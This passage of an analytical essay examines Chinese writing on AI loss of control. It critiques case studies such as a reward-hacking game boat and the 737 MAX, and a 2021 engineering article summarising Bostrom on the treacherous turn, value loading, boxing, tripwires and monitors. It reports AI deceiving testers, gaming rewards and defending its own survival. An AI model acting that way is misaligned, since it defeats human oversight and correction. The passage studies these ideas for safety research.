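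Wang mentions that this was a video game, but calls the program an "intelligent robot" and ends the story with a "fire", after which the robot 撞到他人 ("hit others"), a phrase that normally refers to people. OpenAI's researchers described the fires and collisions as happening throughout, but Wang puts them at the end, as the consequence. A reader who has just read about the crushed worker could easily picture an injury. Wang similarly describes a film that Stuart Russell of Berkeley showed at a United Nations meeting in 2017, in which tiny drones kill a classroom of students, without ever mentioning that the scene is fiction.

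The more important omission is that people chose a score that rewarded the boat's shortcut. Wang says only that the boat learned an unexpected shortcut, which is true. DeepMind (2020) had used the same boat that April to explain "specification gaming", a term Wang doesn't use, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose. Chinese authors aren't the only ones who class the boat among accidents. The AI Incident Database, an English-language collection of harms from AI, also lists it.

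Of Wang's foreign cases, the account of Gordon Briggs's robot differs most from its original source. Wang reports that Briggs wrote a program that lets a robot refuse human commands when it recognises a threat to its own safety. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, describes a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a surface. When a person tells it to walk forward, it refuses because its sonar detects no support ahead. When the person repeats the command, it answers that this is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and it walks on the next command.

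Briggs and Scheutz wrote the rule behind this as

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

which means that a robot α takes on a goal φ if it has an obligation to do so and has no permission to refrain. The obligation comes from the rank of the person who gives the order, and some goals are reserved for an administrator. Permission to refrain comes from a second rule, under which a goal is unsafe if it might harm any agent, a person as well as the robot. A promise to catch the robot creates an exception. The robot can also refuse an order because the speaker doesn't have the right role. Engineers would want both features in a machine that strangers can talk to, and neither has anything to do with rebellion. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, Briggs and Scheutz themselves argued that the real threat came from malicious or misunderstood commands.

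China Daily published the story in 2015, five years before Wang used it. *Robots are learning to DISOBEY humans*, a bilingual lesson for learners of English, translated a Daily Mail article that set the experiment beside Asimov's laws and warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The lesson translated a phrase about AI that could "spiral out of our control" as 失控, but it kept the promise to catch the robot and the robot's agreement. Wang, who cites the *Mirror*, omits both details, so in Wang's account the robot simply disobeys.

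The Boeing case is about MCAS, an automatic system. FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report to the American aviation regulator, describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which improves how the aircraft handles when its nose moves up or down. MCAS pushed the nose down in certain conditions if a sensor showed it at too steep an angle to the airflow. Wang writes that MCAS misinterpreted the sensor's data and could veto the pilots.

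MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as its designers had intended; it didn't misinterpret anything. In a safety directive, the FAA (2020) warned that a falsely high angle reading from one sensor could push the nose down repeatedly. The agency's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of force MCAS could apply among the design's safety issues. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, also attributes the crash to repeated nose-down commands after a false reading. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disputes other parts of that report and thinks a bird probably knocked off the sensor's vane, but it agrees about MCAS.

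MCAS followed fixed rules and learned nothing, so it falls outside Wang's own definition of AI loss of control. Wang also quotes a broader definition from an American defence bill, covering systems that act rationally in unpredictable surroundings without adequate human supervision, which might be stretched to include MCAS. The word "veto" is also too strong, since pilots could counter MCAS with the trim switches, although it would start again. Still, this is the case in which people most clearly tried to overrule a machine and failed.

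The last case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to Wang, the trader Navinder Singh Sarao used a high-frequency trading program that set off herd selling by many other programs. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission had published joint findings in September 2010 that don't mention Sarao. The agencies gave the main role to a large investor that used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly traded them among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall.

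Sarao became part of the official account in 2015, when the authorities charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. The CFTC argued that he had contributed to an imbalance of orders, one of the conditions that led to the crash. Wang treated Sarao's trading as the whole cause and left out the large investor. Because Sarao was manipulating the market on purpose, his case fits better with Wang's cases of fraud. The herd of selling programs is closer to what the regulators found, and it is a real control problem because nobody had planned how the programs would affect one another.

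Wang had no case in which people tried to stop a learning system and failed, which is what the definition seems to call for. Of the five cases, only the boat involved a machine that learned, and its makers could have closed the game at any time. The 737 MAX pilots were the only people who lost a struggle with a machine, and that machine couldn't learn. None of the five cases is Chinese. The few Chinese cases Wang uses elsewhere, such as a platform that cracked passwords and a team that hacked a Tesla, concern crime and hacking. Wang's article shows the same preference for foreign cases that Zhu found in social-science journals, though it focuses far more on accidents.

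### Strong AI without consciousness

Wang expected worse to come, and distinguished two kinds of "strong AI" (强人工智能). "Strong AI 1" would at some point become conscious and try to control humanity. Wang considered this unattainable and called it more a philosophical idea than a scientific one, citing the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming's view that brain research couldn't yet explain how consciousness arises in living things. That is a poor argument, since people have often built things before they could explain them. But Wang's concern depends little on it, because Wang thought a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

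"Strong AI 2" needs only the ability to change its goals, or form new ones, and then act on them. Wang calls this quality 异化 (yihua, "alienation"), a word the State Council had applied to robots in its 2017 plan without explaining it. Wang defines it as a machine's goals and behaviour departing from the logic of its design.

Wang proposes seven paths to such a machine. Engineers might release fully autonomous systems into society, as a South Korean company has nearly done with an automatic gun turret. AI systems might learn from one another, as Toyota's robots do by sharing experience, or from their users, without going through a central server. A system might improve its own code. Its behaviour might mutate when it applies old knowledge in a new setting. It might start as a "seed AI" that forms its own framework of goals. Or researchers might build AI from biological material, such as artificial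 memories and small brains grown in a dish.

Wang's examples show little progress along these paths, because the machines did new things but none chose a new goal. For self-improvement, Wang cites Google's AutoML of 2017. It searched for better neural-network designs, and Google's engineers decided what counted as better, contrary to the claim that it invented new AI systems entirely outside human control. The seed AI is a robot from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University that built a model of its own body and used it to pick up objects and write, tasks the researchers had chosen. The example of mutation is a Russian robot called Promobot that twice "tried to escape" from a laboratory within a week, a story that gave Promobot good publicity.

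A bigger problem is that a machine can be dangerous without choosing its own goal. OpenAI's boat pursued only the score it had been given, and a far more capable program with a badly chosen score would still not be a "strong AI 2". This possibility is central to Nick Bostrom's theory of superintelligence. Wang cites Bostrom on existential risk and on the stages by which a superintelligence might seize power, but not on this point. Anyone who used Wang's definition to decide which systems to watch would look for machines that abandon their design, and could miss machines that are dangerous because they follow a bad one.

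Wang gives no date for strong AI 2 but calls it highly probable given enough time, because AI researchers are always trying to make their systems more autonomous and better at improving themselves.

### Liu Yidong and knowledge that causes destruction

Some of these ideas came from within China. Wang cites four works by Liu Yidong, a colleague at the same institute, who in 1999 introduced the term 致毁知识 (zhihui zhishi), meaning knowledge that causes destruction, such as the principle behind the atomic bomb. As Wang summarises it, Liu argues that the risks from science keep growing while society's defences against them fail.

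Liu was writing about 失控 early on, in a two-part 2002 article called 试论科学技术知识增长的失控, "On the loss of control over the growth of scientific and technological knowledge". The title refers to loss of control over research as a whole, and a disobedient machine would be one of its many products. Wang credits the same article with the idea that AI could itself produce destructive knowledge. A later article added that AI could outwit people and do harm before it surpassed them in everything.

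Liu also described four dilemmas, which Wang repeats. People keep making big mistakes (the prisoner's dilemma). The mistakes are hard to correct (the "high-speed train" dilemma), and later benefits can't cancel the damage (the "double-edged sword"). Such mistakes also become easier to make, so that an ordinary person or a robot could make one (the "magic ring"). This last dilemma is the only one that depends much on technology, and it is the most persuasive. It also explains why Wang moves so easily between machines out of control and terrorists with drones, because if the trouble is dangerous knowledge that nobody can contain, it matters less whether a person or a machine uses it.

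Given Liu's work, we can't assume that every Chinese author who worried about uncontrolled AI got the idea from Bostrom. Wang had clearly read both Liu and Bostrom.

### Whether ethics codes and company promises fail

Wang counts more than 70 sets of AI ethics rules worldwide, including the 23 Asilomar principles, which researchers and others agreed on at a 2017 conference in California. Wang praises the Asilomar principles for their detailed safety rules and names six, including human control and limits on AI that improves itself. "Capability caution", which advises against assuming any upper limit on what future AI can do, appears as 性能警示, roughly "performance warning", which an engineer might take for a label on a machine. Wang then complains that existing codes are too vague.

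Wang argues against relying on ethics codes, first because they have no penalties. About 2,400 researchers signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in July 2018, but two months later Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on such weapons in Geneva. Google set up an ethics board and still took part in Project Maven, an American military AI project, until its employees protested. The Dutch peace group PAX examined 50 technology companies and classed 21 as high concern. Wang adds that terrorists ignore codes. Scientists also believe that research should have no forbidden zones, so hardly anyone follows Joseph Redmon, the inventor of a well-known image-recognition program, who gave up computer vision because of its military uses and its effect on privacy.

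These examples are weaker evidence than Wang suggests. The governments in Geneva hadn't signed the researchers' pledge, so they didn't break it. Moral pressure from Google's employees got the company to leave Project Maven. Wang had reason to doubt that Google would stay away, but a company that changes course under protest is an odd example of ethics having no effect. Wang also lists AlphaGo among the uncontrollable technologies that Google built despite its principles, though it only played Go. Wang doesn't consider companies that quietly dropped projects for ethical reasons, though these would be hard to find.

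Wang proposes "red lines" in research, with fines, loss of funding and prosecution for those who cross them. Wang also wants scientists and social scientists to assess risks together, starting from the harm a technology could do, and to regularly publish a map of future risks. Laws would certainly bind companies better than a code does, but the same governments that refused to negotiate in Geneva would have to pass them. Perhaps for this reason, Wang ends by suggesting that two or three companies could agree on practical rules among themselves, despite having just said that profit usually wins when companies regulate themselves.

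### Electronics, standards and police journals

Wang's review of Chinese research shows how widely discussion of AI risk had spread by 2020. It covers nine articles, two from 2019 and seven from the first half of 2020. 汪小娟 wrote about sources of risk in *信息技术与标准化*, a journal on information technology standards. 郝英好 discussed safety and governance in the journal of a state defence company's electronics research academy. 朱一玮 wrote about AI as a tool for crime in the journal of Shanghai's police college, and 赵瑞琦 wrote about cybersecurity in a media studies journal. The others appeared in journals of law, security studies and general social science.

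It was mostly the word "risk" that spread. Judging by their titles and Wang's summaries, these nine articles were about criminals, data, ideology and hostile states, the usual concerns of their readers. The one clear exception is an article in *文化纵横*, a magazine of ideas, by 陈小平, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China. It listed 技术失控 (loss of control over the technology) separately from 应用失控 (loss of control over its use). Because Wang chose the nine articles, they can't show how common each subject was, but Wang had good reason to include articles about machines escaping control and found hardly any.

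Wang also points to the white paper on AI 安全 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, which engineers were more likely to see than an essay by a historian. Translated extracts are in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019). CAICT's six classes of risk were:

- cybersecurity, such as weaknesses and back doors in software
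- data security, including biased training data and leaks of private information
- algorithmic security, including models that nobody can explain
- information security, which concerns what AI spreads and says
- societal security, from unemployment to physical injury
- national security, in military affairs and the political system

None of the six is loss of control, and an accident with a robot would presumably come under algorithms or physical injury. In DigiChina's translation, the word "controllable" appears in "controllable ecology", meaning an industry without bottlenecks, and in the "secure and controllable" development of chips, sensors and basic algorithms, which was supposed to end a foreign "stranglehold". CAICT also made it a research goal to move AI from specialised towards general intelligence with international help, which was what Wang feared.

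Still, CAICT had borrowed from Asilomar. It named the principles in its introduction, and a sentence in its recommendations calls for AI to be more consistent with human values, for countries to avoid an AI arms race and for all of society to share the prosperity that AI creates. Three of the Asilomar principles are worded very similarly, though the one on arms races covers only lethal autonomous weapons. The sentence includes nothing from the principles on human control or self-improving AI, so an engineer who knew Asilomar only from these recommendations would have thought it was about fairness and peace.

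### From Chernobyl to the case against nuclear comparisons

Writers kept looking for a suitable disaster after 2020. Weng (2025) warned of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*. Weng was then a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. The article cites Bostrom on machines that improve themselves faster than people can control them, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, co-written by Dario Amodei, on a cleaning robot that pursues a badly set goal. Weng learned from the cleaning robot example that a system can go against its designers' intentions while achieving the target they trained it for, which Wang had missed in the boat example.

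Weng argues that ordinary risk management looks at how a danger develops and what damage results, but that for AI, officials should also study the source of the danger and what the damage leads to in later generations. Weng proposes safeguards for each of these four stages. AI systems should explain their decisions, and outside auditors should check them. Critical systems should have a physical cut-off separate from the software, like the relays that trip a faulty power circuit. Cities should keep a simple offline system for water and electricity. If one country detects an extreme danger, all countries should freeze the same functions in similar systems until they have checked them. Weng also suggests that a few people should live entirely apart from AI, like the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, so that AI can't predict them.

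Several of these are sensible engineering, and the cut-off is a more exact idea of control than anything in Wang's article. But Weng uses Chernobyl only to convey how bad an accident could be, and never discusses what went wrong there. The reactor had a dangerous design, and the operators had disabled safety systems.

The flash crash appears again, as an example of small errors that AI magnifies in an irreversible chain. The example fits poorly, because most prices had recovered within half an hour and the exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades. Weng translates "flash crash" as 闪电熔断, but 熔断 means an automatic halt in trading, and a halt of that kind stopped the fall in 2010.

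In the same year, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University attacked any comparison of AI to nuclear technology in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. They were answering foreign authors such as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted governments to restrict powerful AI as they restrict nuclear technology, and Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control as a model. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for an AI agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

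Su and Jia object that AI spreads differently from nuclear weapons. Governments developed nuclear weapons in secret, with scarce materials and large plants that others could watch. AI depends on open research and has uses in almost every industry, which in their view makes it more like solar power. Regulators of nuclear technology know what the danger is but not where it is, while nobody knows either about AI, which Su and Jia call "shared ignorance" (共同无知). The nuclear comparison also casts China and the United States as Cold War enemies, although their economies depend on each other, and gives American hawks an argument for cutting off China's chip supply. Su and Jia cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models as evidence that such blockades don't work. They would rather compare AI with electricity, the steam engine or the internet, and AI regulation with food regulation.

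The point about rivalry is a good one, and so is the warning that people choose comparisons to suit policies they already favour. That warning applies to Su and Jia as well, since a comparison with electricity suits a country that wants access to foreign technology. Some of their reasoning also leads back to the nuclear comparison. They say that regulators should control the components that allow AI to spread instead of the finished product, which is much like what nuclear inspectors do when they track uranium. They also consider it urgent to reassure the public, but if nobody knows what the risks are, that is hardly a reason for reassurance.

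They say little about losing control of AI, except that talk of superintelligence and doomsday shouldn't crowd out present problems. They object to comparing AI with weapons and their spread. Weng drew a comparison with an accident at a power station, and most of the objections don't apply to that, because a country can require a separate off switch without restricting who may build the machine.

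Wang had already quoted a passage on killer robots in which PAX warned of a global arms race where such weapons would be cheap and common because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no materials that are hard to get. PAX saw this ease of spreading as part of the danger, and Su and Jia rely mainly on the same difference to argue that nuclear-style controls won't fit AI.

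## A 2021 article that brought Bostrom's control problem to an engineering academy's journal

Wang Yanyu borrowed the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of the stages by which a superintelligent machine might seize power. Ten months later, seven computer scientists at Peking University drew on Bostrom for ways to prevent this. Their article, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), summarised much of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for readers of 中国工程科学 (Strategic Study of CAE), the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. A large part of the book is about what Bostrom calls the control problem, or how people can make sure that a machine far more intelligent than they are does what they want.

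The last two of the seven authors were prominent. Huang Tiejun headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, and Gao Wen had lectured to the Politburo in 2018. The Academy of Engineering paid for the work through its project on the 安全 (anquan) and independent control of AI, which is why an article on superintelligence appeared alongside one on domestic chips. The journal received the article on 7 April 2021, had a revised version by 25 April and put it online on 1 June. This schedule left little time to catch the conflicts between some of its recommendations.

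### Arguments over strong AI, 2015 to 2018

Chinese computer scientists were already arguing about superintelligence in 2015. That January the American blogger Tim Urban published an essay on the subject that drew heavily on Bostrom, and by February a Chinese translation was spreading on WeChat. 王威廉 (2015), then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether the "singularity theory" behind the essay was science or junk in *奇点理论*, a column in the China Computer Federation's magazine. 王威廉 reported that many readers were asking whether humanity could now only wait to die, and complained of hand-drawn charts with no real data behind them.

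Huang was more hopeful. That same January, Huang asked in 中华读书报 (China Reading Weekly) whether people could build a "super brain". According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a critical essay on Substack, Huang saw no fundamental barrier and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Huang hoped such a brain would be less narrow-minded than humans, who might merge into its evolution, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

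Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who wrote a best-selling Chinese textbook on machine learning, thought researchers should not pursue strong AI. In a People's Daily profile of November 2017, which appears in English as Nanjing University's *Artificial Intelligence*, he described strong AI as the attempt to make robots at least as smart as people. He said scientists mostly worked on weak AI, which imitates particular human abilities. Two months later, in the magazine that had run 王威廉's column, he argued that mainstream research had never aimed at strong AI and that existing techniques would not turn into it by themselves. He added that serious researchers should not pursue it even if it were possible.

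Huang replied in the next issue, arguing that people could not stay satisfied with weak AI, that no one could halt the evolution of intelligence, and that science still had to explain consciousness.

Liu and colleagues, Huang among them, list both positions in their introduction, then conclude that researchers need safeguards and codes of conduct because the research brings both risks and opportunities. They side with Huang without answering Zhou. If strong AI is as dangerous as the rest of the article suggests, the obvious safeguard is not to build it, and they never explain why they reject that option.

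Many people in China shared their position. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, surveyed 1,032 people between May and July 2021, with some help from Huang in planning the survey and reaching participants. About 77 percent thought people should develop strong AI and 68 percent thought it would pose a risk to human existence, so many of those who expected the danger wanted to go ahead anyway. Both figures were slightly higher among the 63 participants with honours from AI and computing bodies. The survey circulated through WeChat and groups of friends, so its results can't be generalised to Chinese engineers or the public.

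### Three sources of risk

Liu and colleagues use 强人工智能 ("strong AI") and AGI interchangeably for systems that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour. But they also attribute consciousness, values, a worldview and possibly biological instincts to these systems, and call such a system a "machine with a soul". They trace the danger to three sources.

One is that nobody can fully explain what a model does (模型的不可解释性). If a computer diagnoses a patient and the doctor can't tell which factors it considered, the doctor can judge its reliability only from statistics. The authors expect the same problem with the "neurocomputer", a machine built from artificial neurons that signal through brief electrical spikes, as brain cells do. When it classifies something, its builders don't know whether noise in the spikes affected the result.

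Algorithms and hardware can also be unreliable (算法及硬件的不可靠性). Designers may overlook a situation, or the hardware may not run the software properly. The article mentions a European rocket that failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could hold. It also includes hacking in this category, and the authors expect hackers to attack AGI as soon as people use it widely.

The third source is the uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness (自主意识的不可控性). The authors write that people can control the first version of an AGI well enough, but that it may then design its own rules for evolving, more efficiently than its makers could. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, until it understood far more than people can. Bostrom, following the mathematician I. J. Good, calls this an intelligence explosion. A conscious AGI could also share information with others of its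 kind and gradually take over human activities. Nobody would know whether the law should treat it as a subject or as property.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* matches these sources to three that Western researchers already used: assurance (being able to check a system), robustness and specification. The first two pairs fit, but the third doesn't. A specification problem arises when people describe their goals badly and the machine pursues what they described, whereas Liu and colleagues are worried here about a machine that becomes conscious and develops different goals.

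### Capability, motivation and behaviour

In their abstract, the authors promise a system for assessing these risks (安全风险评估体系), but the article has none of the scales, thresholds or tests that engineers would expect. It discusses the risks under three headings.

To describe AI's capability, the authors borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, citing Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). Human abilities form a landscape in which tasks that are harder for computers sit higher, and the sea rises as computers improve. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design. Computers then replace human researchers, and nobody can permanently guarantee that the algorithms designed by computers are reliable.

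The discussion of motivation begins with people's motives. The authors ask how to avoid an arms race in AI weapons and how to keep automation from making society more unequal. They then discuss the machine's motives and Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

In Bostrom's version, an AI that wants something its makers would object to has good reason to behave well while they can still switch it off. As it gets smarter it behaves better, because it understands more about what they hope to see. It stops cooperating only once it is strong enough to win. The danger is that good behaviour in tests looks the same whether the machine is friendly or just waiting. One can write this as odds:

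P(safe | passed) / P(unsafe | passed) = [P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × [P(passed | safe) / P(passed | unsafe)]

If both kinds of machine nearly always pass, the last fraction is close to 1, and the tests leave everyone about as uncertain as before.

Liu and colleagues leave the pretence out of their description of the turn. They write that once AI surpasses people in every ability and becomes conscious, it will be difficult to judge whether it will go on obeying. Later they call the turn a "stage", so disobedience seems to be part of the AI's development rather than a plan it had hidden.

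The authors partly make the missing point when they discuss behaviour. They describe control of AGI as a principal-agent problem. In economics, this arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose actions are hard to check, as when shareholders rely on managers. The authors say that an AGI, unlike a manager, could use its superior knowledge to work out different strategies for different situations, so people can learn little about how it will act later by watching it early in development. They conclude that "behaviorist methods may fail", which is the practical lesson of the treacherous turn.

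Bostrom had described two such problems, one between the developers and their machine and the other between the developers and their sponsors. A government or company that sponsors a superintelligence has to worry that its engineers will build it to serve their own interests. Liu and colleagues mention problems between people only to say that the one with AGI is different. A paragraph on sponsors and developers would have been interesting in an article that a state academy commissioned.

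### Choosing a machine's motives

If testing can't reveal what a superintelligence wants, its makers have to choose its motives beforehand. The authors follow Bostrom's four methods closely.

| Method | What the makers do | Difficulty that Liu and colleagues mention |
|---|---|---|
| Direct specification | Write down rules, or describe the results they want | Rules can't cover every case, and a machine can reach a result in unwanted ways |
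| Domesticity | Give the machine modest aims, so that it limits itself | None |
| Augmentation | Start with a system whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent | Its motives may change as its abilities grow |
| Indirect normativity | Specify a process by which the machine works out the right standard | None |

The article's example of rules is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The authors ask what counts as harm, how to weigh one harm against another, what counts as a human, and why the laws leave out animals with feelings and digital minds. All of these questions appear in Bostrom. Zhu had found that most Chinese authors cited such guidelines with approval. Probably because they were reading Bostrom, these authors instead use the laws to illustrate why a short list of rules will fail.

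The example for results is a machine whose goal is to make people smile. It could do this by making them happy or by stimulating their facial muscles. Bostrom calls the second outcome "perverse instantiation", which is much the same fault that DeepMind later called specification gaming.

The article leaves out the next step in Bostrom's example, in which the makers see the problem and change the goal to "make us happy". The machine then puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom included this step to show that better wording may only produce a different disaster. Engineers who read only the first part could reasonably conclude that the makers just needed to write a better specification.

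Liu and colleagues give the other methods a few sentences each. A typical domestic system in Bostrom's book is an "oracle", which is meant to answer questions while affecting the world as little as possible. Defining a small effect is hard, a difficulty Liu and colleagues don't raise. Augmentation might start from a computer copy of a decent person's brain. For indirect normativity, Bostrom discusses at length a proposal by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Liu and colleagues give no example of this method, and an engineer who hadn't read Bostrom would struggle to see what it involves.

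### Loading values

Even a well-chosen motive is useless unless the makers can get it into the machine, a difficulty Bostrom calls the value-loading problem. Liu and colleagues explain, as Bostrom does, that nobody can list the right action for every situation, because the list would be infinitely long. The makers need something more abstract, such as a formula or a rule, from which the machine can work out what to do.

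The article then becomes hard to follow. It calls evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidate rules at random, score them and keep the best, a feasible way to load values. It also says that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by collecting rewards, would let machines accumulate values as they meet new problems. But the next paragraph describes human values as the product of millions of years of evolution and says they would be extremely difficult to reproduce without emulating a whole brain in a computer. The Substack essay describes this sudden change of direction as incoherent, "more like a ramble of some related thoughts".

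The article's order of ideas makes more sense beside Bostrom's chapter on acquiring values, which lists possible methods. Evolutionary selection comes near the start, then reinforcement learning, then the way children pick up values as they grow. Bostrom notes that this last mechanism is probably so closely fitted to the human brain that only a brain emulation could use it. Liu and colleagues seem to have condensed the list into two paragraphs without making clear that each item is a separate proposal.

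The article also omits Bostrom's judgments of these methods. Bostrom thinks evolution is an unpromising way to load values, because a powerful search may find a design that scores well but isn't what people meant. He thinks reinforcement learning is no better, because a clever enough machine may take control of its own reward signal and ignore the task. This is the same problem as in the smile example, and OpenAI's boat had shown a harmless version of it in 2016. An engineer who followed the article's advice on loading values could build the kind of machine it warns about a page earlier.

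### The ideas that did not come across

Bostrom spends a chapter on why a superintelligence might turn against people. Two claims carry most of the argument.

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips, so intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a wide range of goals give a machine the same reasons to stay switched on, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources. For example, a machine will achieve less of its goal if someone turns it off, whatever that goal is. Together, the two claims explain how a machine without malice could be extremely dangerous.

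Neither claim appears in the 2021 article. The authors call it a "reasonable assumption" that superintelligence may betray people, without giving either argument. The omission matters because orthogonality is the best objection to Huang's older hope that a super brain would be less narrow-minded than its makers. If orthogonality holds, a super brain might still be less narrow-minded, but not because it is more intelligent.

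The year before, Fang Bingxing, a Chinese engineer who directed a national engineering laboratory for network security at Guangzhou University, had described something closer to instrumental convergence. In a 2020 passage quoted by Wasil and Durgin (2024) in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, he warned that AI systems might evolve to the point of defending their "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. In Bostrom's version, a machine would have reason to protect itself even without believing it had such a right, because being switched off would interfere with its task.

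The authors also left out most of Bostrom's methods for limiting what a machine can do, as opposed to what it wants. There are four:

- boxing, or confinement, which cuts the machine off from the world outside
- incentives, which make cooperation pay
- stunting, which keeps the machine slow or ignorant
- tripwires, which are tests that shut the machine down when they detect something dangerous

Liu and colleagues say that choosing motives improves human control compared with limiting abilities. They don't go through the ways of limiting abilities, but they reinvent parts of them. Their plan to restrict an AGI's permissions is a mild form of confinement, and their plan to have a monitor interrupt the machine when its behaviour looks wrong is a tripwire. In the conclusion, they write that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. That would be a severe form of stunting,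 and it contradicts their earlier advice to base AGI on systems that "learn to learn".

These omissions are strange for an engineering journal because boxes, cut-offs and alarms are the part of Bostrom's book closest to what engineers do. Bostrom thought them useful mainly as temporary measures, since a superintelligence might talk its way out of a box or fool a tripwire. That may be why the authors left them out, but the same objection applies to their own monitor.

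### What came from Tegmark and from "Concrete Problems"

The 2021 article seems to draw more on *Life 3.0* than its single citation suggests. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides research on making AI safe into four areas. Verification means checking that engineers built the system correctly, validation that they built the right system, security that it can withstand attack, and control that a person can take over when something goes wrong. The article's passage on unreliability covers a design error, a failed assumption and hackers, in that order, and a later passage mentions airliners whose crews couldn't switch to manual flight. Both works also describe the Ariane 5 rocket that exploded in 1996.

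The authors cite Chinese articles for these cases, one on rocket failures from a space magazine and one on high-frequency trading from a law journal. They use the law journal article as their source for the flash crash, which they treat, much as Bostrom had, as an example of an assumption that stopped holding. They may have found the cases in the foreign books and looked for Chinese references afterwards. A reader who went only by the footnotes would count both as domestic examples.

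By contrast, the 2021 article cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, but takes almost nothing from it. The citation appears once, in the introduction, as evidence that the American laboratory OpenAI had analysed possible security problems. Only one of the paper's six authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and three worked at Google.

That paper would have suited the journal well. It sets out five research problems using ordinary machines. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects), or hide a mess so that it can't see it (reward hacking). People may be too busy to check its work (scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), or carry habits from an office to a factory where they are dangerous (distributional shift). None of these problems requires superintelligence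 or consciousness, and most would make sense to someone who runs a production line. Weng later borrowed the robot from this paper, but engineers who relied on the 2021 article would not have heard of the paper.

More recent work was available too. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists the problems researchers had found with AGI and surveys designs for solving them. Like Liu and colleagues, it starts from Bostrom, but they don't cite it. By relying so much on a book from 2014, they missed several years of work in which computer scientists turned Bostrom's questions into technical ones.

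### What the authors added

The most original proposal is to monitor AGI with trusted computing. In a trusted computer, a protected component checks each piece of software against a record of what it should contain before it runs. If someone has altered the code, the check fails. The authors compare this to an immune system. Chinese advocates of trusted computing, such as the academician Shen Changxiang, had long made the same comparison, so the idea very likely came from Chinese cybersecurity.

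Trusted computing checks whether a machine is running the software its owner installed. An AGI with bad goals might pass, because nobody tampered with it. The authors seem to see this, since they want to extend the checks from code to behaviour. A monitor would analyse the machine's actions over time, check whether they reflect reasonable values and interrupt any that don't. But somebody would have to define which actions are reasonable, which is the difficulty they described with Asimov's laws. They had also just warned that behaviourist methods may fail. A monitor that cuts power when a robot enters a forbidden area could still be useful, because its designers would only have to specify the area, without defining human values.

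They would also divide the machine into a "value network" (价值观网络) and an "action network" (行为网络), with the first guiding the second. Because the value network is too complicated to constrain, engineers would add explicit rules to the action network. Here 价值观 means values in the moral sense, unlike in reinforcement learning, where a value network estimates how much reward a situation will bring. Putting the rules where they can stop an action is sensible engineering, but it gives up on controlling the machine's values.

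Huang's field was brain-inspired computing, and four of the article's 23 references are to Huang's work. Liu and colleagues recommend modelling AGI on the structure of the human brain, partly to make it easier to interpret. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that nobody can tell whether noise affects a neurocomputer's results. Bostrom thought that AI loosely copied from the brain might be especially unsafe, because engineers could get it to work without understanding it. Liu and colleagues don't mention this warning, although it concerns the kind of machine they hoped to build.

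They want standards for four things: model design, training methods, datasets and security guarantees. The first three are mainly about making AI faster and easier to reproduce. Their example of success is CUDA, the software that lets programmers run neural networks on Nvidia's chips, even though their project is about independence from foreign technology. Only the fourth is directly about safety, and they say little more about it than that the standards should be general, clear and executable.

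The article also has a section on training people, including entrepreneurs with a talent for "commercial promotion and demand expansion". This has no obvious connection with superintelligence, but advice on talent and international cooperation is common in Chinese strategic studies, and the authors probably included it because a report to the Academy was expected to have it. On cooperation, they cite a 2018 European declaration on AI. According to the English version, 25 EU member states signed it in Norway, but the signatories were 24 member states and Norway, and they signed it in Brussels.

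### Whether the danger depends on consciousness

Because the authors left out Bostrom's reasons for expecting trouble, they needed another explanation of why a machine would stop obeying, and they gave consciousness as the cause.

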